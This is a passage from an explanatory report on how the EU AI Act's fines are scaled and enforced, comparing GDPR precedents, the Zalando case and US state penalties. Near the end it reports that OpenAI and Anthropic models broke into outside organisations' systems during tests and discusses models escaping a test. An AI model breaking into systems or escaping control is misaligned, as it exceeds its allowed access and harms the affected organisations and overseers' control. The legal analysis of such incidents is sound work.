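Zalando disputed the Commission's count of its users. Its site sells its own goods and those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part is a platform under the law. Based on the value of the goods sold, Zalando estimated that this part had about 30 million users. The press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains why the General Court upheld the Commission's figure of more than 83 million. Customers who looked at a product often saw the same page whoever sold it, and learned the seller's identity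 only after choosing a size. Zalando could not separate the people who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

Zalando's lack of data raised its user count, whereas elsewhere in AI rules a provider that collects no data on harm may be able to call its risk low. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the law is applied unevenly because there is no common counting method. The complaint has some force, because companies need to know in advance which visitors count. But Zalando designed the pages that made its users impossible to separate, and only Zalando could have recorded the difference.

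Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that one of its six grounds is that the General Court reversed the burden of proof. No judgment on the appeal is known. If Zalando loses, the Commission could use similar reasoning against an AI developer that cannot separate the compute it used for training, which counts towards the 10^25 threshold, from the compute it used for safety tests, which does not. If Zalando wins, the Commission may have to show how much compute went into training, using records that only the developer holds.

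## Fines: how they are scaled and who pays them

A firm that loses an argument about its duties may be fined, and the firm's size then matters again. Article 99 of the AI Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A fine must therefore be large enough that a firm cannot treat it as a business expense, but no larger than the breach deserves. The Act sets maximum amounts, and national authorities choose the figure within those limits, or the Commission does for the models and systems it supervises.

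### The maximum for one breach

Each maximum fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of the offender's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for an SME. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the two figures are €15 million and 3 per cent. In July 2026 the legislators added Article 99(6a), which gives SMCs the lower figure too. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that the new paragraph does not cover banned practices.

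Suppose three providers sell hiring tools and none has done any risk management. The first has 60 staff and a turnover of €10 million. Its maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €300,000, because that is less than €15 million. The second has 600 staff and a turnover of €140 million, so its maximum is €4.2 million, whereas before July it was €15 million. The third has a turnover of €2 billion and can be fined up to €60 million. The table also gives the maximums for other breaches.

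| Breach | Fixed sum and percentage | €10 million (SME) | €140 million (SMC) | €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk or transparency duties | €15 million, 3% | €300,000 | €4.2 million | €60 million |
| Misleading an authority | €7.5 million, 1% | €100,000 | €1.4 million | €20 million |
| Banned practices | €35 million, 7% | €700,000 | €35 million | €140 million |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million, 3% | €15 million | €15 million | €60 million |

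For the high-risk duties, all three firms face the same maximum fine as a share of turnover. The relief therefore gives small firms no advantage over large ones, and only removes a fixed sum that would have been one and a half times the smallest firm's yearly sales. Firms that have just outgrown the SMC class now face the highest maximum relative to turnover. At a turnover of €200 million the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5 per cent, and the percentage cap sets the maximum only above €500 million.

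For banned practices, the jump comes earlier. An SME with sales of €49 million faces a fine of at most €3.4 million, but if its sales grow to €55 million and it is no longer an SME, the maximum is €35 million. An investor can cause the same jump. If a large company buys 30 per cent of the 40-person start-up with €4 million in sales, the start-up becomes an SMC and its maximum rises from €280,000 to €35 million, almost nine times its sales. An authority could hardly call such a fine proportionate, so the firm would have to rely on the authority to set a lower one.

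Article 101, which separately governs fines for providers of general-purpose models, contains no relief for SMEs or SMCs, so a developer with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined €15 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must take "due account" of proportionality and consider the provider's commitments, including those under the code of practice. The lack of relief is consistent with the argument that a model's danger does not depend on who trained it, but it leaves a small developer much less certain about fines than a small maker of hiring tools.

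The AI Office can also fine operators of the AI systems it supervises, such as systems that companies build on their own models. Article 75c, which the Omnibus inserted, applies the Article 99 scale to these fines, including the relief for smaller firms. The Office can add daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to force a firm to comply. That is up to about €1,370 a day for the €10 million firm and €274,000 a day for the €2 billion one.

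### What an authority weighs

Article 99(7), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, lists ten factors for deciding whether to fine a firm and how much. Some concern the harm, such as how long the breach lasted and how many people it affected. Others concern the firm's conduct, including intent or negligence, cooperation, and whether it reported the breach itself. The authority also considers the firm's size, turnover and market share, what it gained from the breach, and fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. If that conduct is also a crime, as with some fake sexual images, the recitals to the EU's Omnibus require member states to respect the rule against punishing the same act twice.

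Size therefore lowers the maximum fine for an SME and is also a factor in setting a fine below the maximum. Member states must also consider the "economic viability" of SMEs and SMCs. The 2024 text applied this requirement to the penalties themselves, whereas the amended text applies it "when imposing penalties", which refers more clearly to the individual decision.

The reliefs can weaken deterrence. If the €10 million firm saved €400,000 by skipping risk management, the maximum fine of €300,000 would still leave it €100,000 better off. The authority could order the firm to withdraw the product, which would probably deter it more than the fine. Turnover is also a rough measure of what a firm can pay. A start-up with €4 million in sales and €100 million from investors faces a fine of at most €120,000, while a reseller with €10 million in sales and €200,000 in profit could lose more than a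 year's profit.

Public bodies are fined under different rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, and by how much. A city that uses an unlawful system to assess benefit claims might therefore pay nothing, while the company that sold it the system pays the full fine.

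### Two court rulings on fault and turnover

The GDPR has the longest record of such fines of any risk-based EU law. Since May 2018 it has required fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, with a maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover for the more serious breaches. The higher figure applies to all firms, including SMEs, so authorities have had to use their judgement to scale fines down. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board let them set the starting amount for the smallest firms at less than 1 per cent of the usual figure.

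In 2019, Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than it needed. A Berlin court ended the case because the authority had not tied the breach to an individual manager or representative. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company directly, without identifying a responsible person, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR.

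Fines under the AI Act will probably also require intention or negligence. Article 101 expressly requires one or the other. Article 99 lists intention and negligence only as a factor, but so does the GDPR, and the court inferred the GDPR's requirement partly from that list.

A fault requirement matters most where the duty is vague. A provider that keeps no logs cannot claim it did nothing wrong, because the Act sets a minimum period for keeping them. But a provider that tested its hiring tool, compared the results with rival products and judged its accuracy "appropriate" can argue that it could not have known the authority would disagree. The authority could still order it to improve the tool, but to fine it, the authority would have to show something close to the claim that no careful provider would have reached that judgement. Proportionality clauses may therefore lead to more orders than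 fines until guidelines and decided cases clarify them.

The other ruling concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, about €200,000, based on the turnover of the group that owned it. A Danish court imposed 100,000 kroner, partly because it counted only ILVA's own turnover. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking" in the competition-law sense, which can include the parent company. The group's economic strength also matters when the authority or court sets the actual fine.

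The AI Act also uses the word "undertaking", so a court may well count group turnover again. A subsidiary with sales of €10 million in a group with turnover of €2 billion would then face a maximum fine of €60 million for breaching the high-risk duties. The ruling prevents a group from making a fine trivial by placing the unlawful activity in a small company, but it does not require a fine close to the maximum.

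### Many fines, and most of the money elsewhere

By early 2025, a public tracker kept by the law firm CMS listed about 2,200 GDPR fines totalling about €5.6 billion. Spain had imposed more than 900 of them, about 40 per cent, but these made up only around 2 per cent of the money. Ireland had imposed fewer than 2 per cent of the fines but about 60 per cent of the money, €3.5 billion. Meta companies owed about €2.8 billion of that, half the European total.

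Most GDPR fines fall on ordinary organisations and sometimes individuals, such as a shopkeeper whose camera films the pavement, but a few technology companies account for most of the total amount fined. As a share of turnover, a very large fine can be no heavier than a small one. Ireland's largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1 per cent of the group's turnover. A café with sales of €200,000 that pays €2,000 loses the same share.

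The two countries also differ for reasons unrelated to how strict they are. Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so its authority leads the cases against them, and these take years. Spain has a quick procedure that cuts a fine by 20 per cent if the offender accepts responsibility and by another 20 per cent if it pays early, provided it gives up an administrative appeal. The two reductions together bring a €10,000 fine down to €6,000, so contesting it rarely makes sense. Some small fines also go to large companies. Vodafone's Spanish company, for example, has received dozens of fines.

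Most cases end without a fine. The privacy group noyb calculated from the authorities' statistics that about 1.3 per cent of cases led to one between 2018 and 2023. Authorities can instead issue a reprimand, which is a formal finding of a breach without a payment. A recital in the GDPR suggests this for minor breaches, or where a fine would be a disproportionate burden on an individual, but it does not mention small companies. In September 2024 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about a German savings bank whose employee had looked at a customer's data without permission. It held that an authority need not fine a firm, or take any other corrective measure, if the firm has already ended the breach and made sure it will not recur.

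Large firms have also benefited from proportionality in court. In 2019 Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because its call centre gave out customer information to anyone who knew the customer's name and date of birth. The regional court in Bonn cut the fine to €900,000 in 2020. It agreed that 1&1 had broken the law but considered the breach minor, and it objected that the authority's method gave turnover too much weight. Fines can also rise, as when Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million but raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after other EU authorities objected.

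### The AI Act so far

As far as public records show, neither the Commission nor any member state has imposed a fine under the AI Act. National authorities have been able to fine firms for banned practices since August 2025 and for most breaches of the transparency duties since August 2026, but they cannot fine breaches of the first high-risk duties until December 2027. Many countries were also slow to set up supervision. Only eight member states had notified their single contact point by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

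The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, so the Office scaled its demands to risk from the start. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

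The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than thirty providers. Some questions concerned safety. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed these subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine under Article 101, even if its model complies with the Act.

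On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first claim did not account for the high-risk duties, which had been postponed.

The most advanced cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was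 assessing the replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but a company can reply that it planned a laboratory test and the model got out by accident. The Commission may have a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. That argument works better if the model was already on the market when the incident happened than if the company had never released it.

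### US states

US states have collected large sums over AI, but mainly under older laws. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion for using facial recognition on users' photographs without consent, under a 2009 law on biometric data. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the attorney general alleged that it had not tested its AI lending model for unfair effects. Pieces Technologies, a small Texas company that sold hospitals software for summarising patient records, settled with Texas in 2024 over claims about the software's accuracy. It paid nothing but had to disclose the product's limits. In these three cases larger firms paid more, but the alleged wrongs differed too much to establish a pattern.

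No penalty under California's SB 53 is publicly known. The law ties the amount to the severity of the breach but caps it at $1 million per violation. Because the law's revenue threshold is $500 million, the fine for one breach of the duty to follow a safety framework is at most 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. As a share of revenue, the EU maximum is fifteen times higher. Texas's 2026 AI law sets fines of up to $200,000 for most single violations and gives firms 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. A $200,000 fine is severe for a firm with $2 million in revenue but negligible for a large developer.

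### Lighter fines or fewer investigations?

Small firms pay smaller fines in euros, but it is unknown whether they pay less relative to what they can afford, because the trackers list offenders and amounts without systematically recording turnover. Authorities do not always spare small firms, since many of Spain's GDPR fines fell on small businesses and individuals.

Any one small firm is very unlikely to be fined. The EU has roughly 25 million SMEs, so even if each of the 2,200 GDPR fines issued over almost seven years had gone to a different SME, fewer than one in 10,000 would have been fined. If only 300 of the fines had gone to the EU's roughly 50,000 large firms, the rate among them would have been about one in 170. Large firms handle far more people's data and attract more complaints, so this difference does not prove favouritism.

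The AI Act has so far produced no comparable evidence. The Commission sent its requests to companies that develop models, and TIC's en la Web points out that they were not aimed at the small firms that build products on those models. Some of the thirty or more recipients may be small, but Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for them. No authority can yet investigate small makers of high-risk systems under the AI Act's rules for those systems, because the rules have been postponed.

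The GDPR's fixed sum has already led to large fines for one small AI company, Clearview AI, an American firm that copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview disputes that EU law applies to it, and the Dutch authority noted that the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour.

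The AI Act now bans this kind of scraping but sets a lower maximum fine for small firms. If Clearview counts as an SME and has a turnover of €15 million, each authority could fine it at most €1.05 million, about a twentieth of what Italy imposed. Data protection authorities could still act under the GDPR, but the AI Act's lower maximum, meant for small firms acting in good faith, also protects a small firm whose whole business is a banned practice.

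Article 99(11) requires member states to report their fines to the Commission every year, but not to record the size or turnover of the firms they fined. Without those figures, the reports will show how much money authorities collected but not whether small firms paid more than their share.
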